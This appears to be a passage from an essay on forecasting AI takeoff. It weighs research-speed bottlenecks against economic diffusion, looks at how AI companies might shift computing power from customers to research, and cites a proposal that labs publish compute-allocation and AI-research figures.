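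| Computing power | Mostly serves customers | Shifts from customers to research |
| Revenue | Spreads to many industries before AI leads most research | Still comes mainly from programming when AI leads most research |

The pace of progress is the most useful of these. If a bottleneck limits research to two to four times its old speed, current AI will have years to spread through the economy. If not, the economy will probably fall further behind AI progress. We can't tell which will happen from a single company's benchmark scores, because they mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and AI may speed up progress on those tasks first.

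An AI company has to divide its computing power between serving customers and doing research. It has reason to serve customers while that earns more, but once AI becomes valuable enough as a researcher, the company may prefer to use the chips for research. Revenue could then level off just as research accelerated, and outsiders might mistake this for a lack of demand. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power and how much of their research AI does. Without such figures, most people would have to infer the start of a takeoff from the models that companies chose to release.

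The 2027 forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development. If companies or governments deliberately held back the next generation of models while businesses went on adopting the current one, AI's economic impact would have time to catch up with its capabilities, and Christiano's prediction would be more likely to come true.
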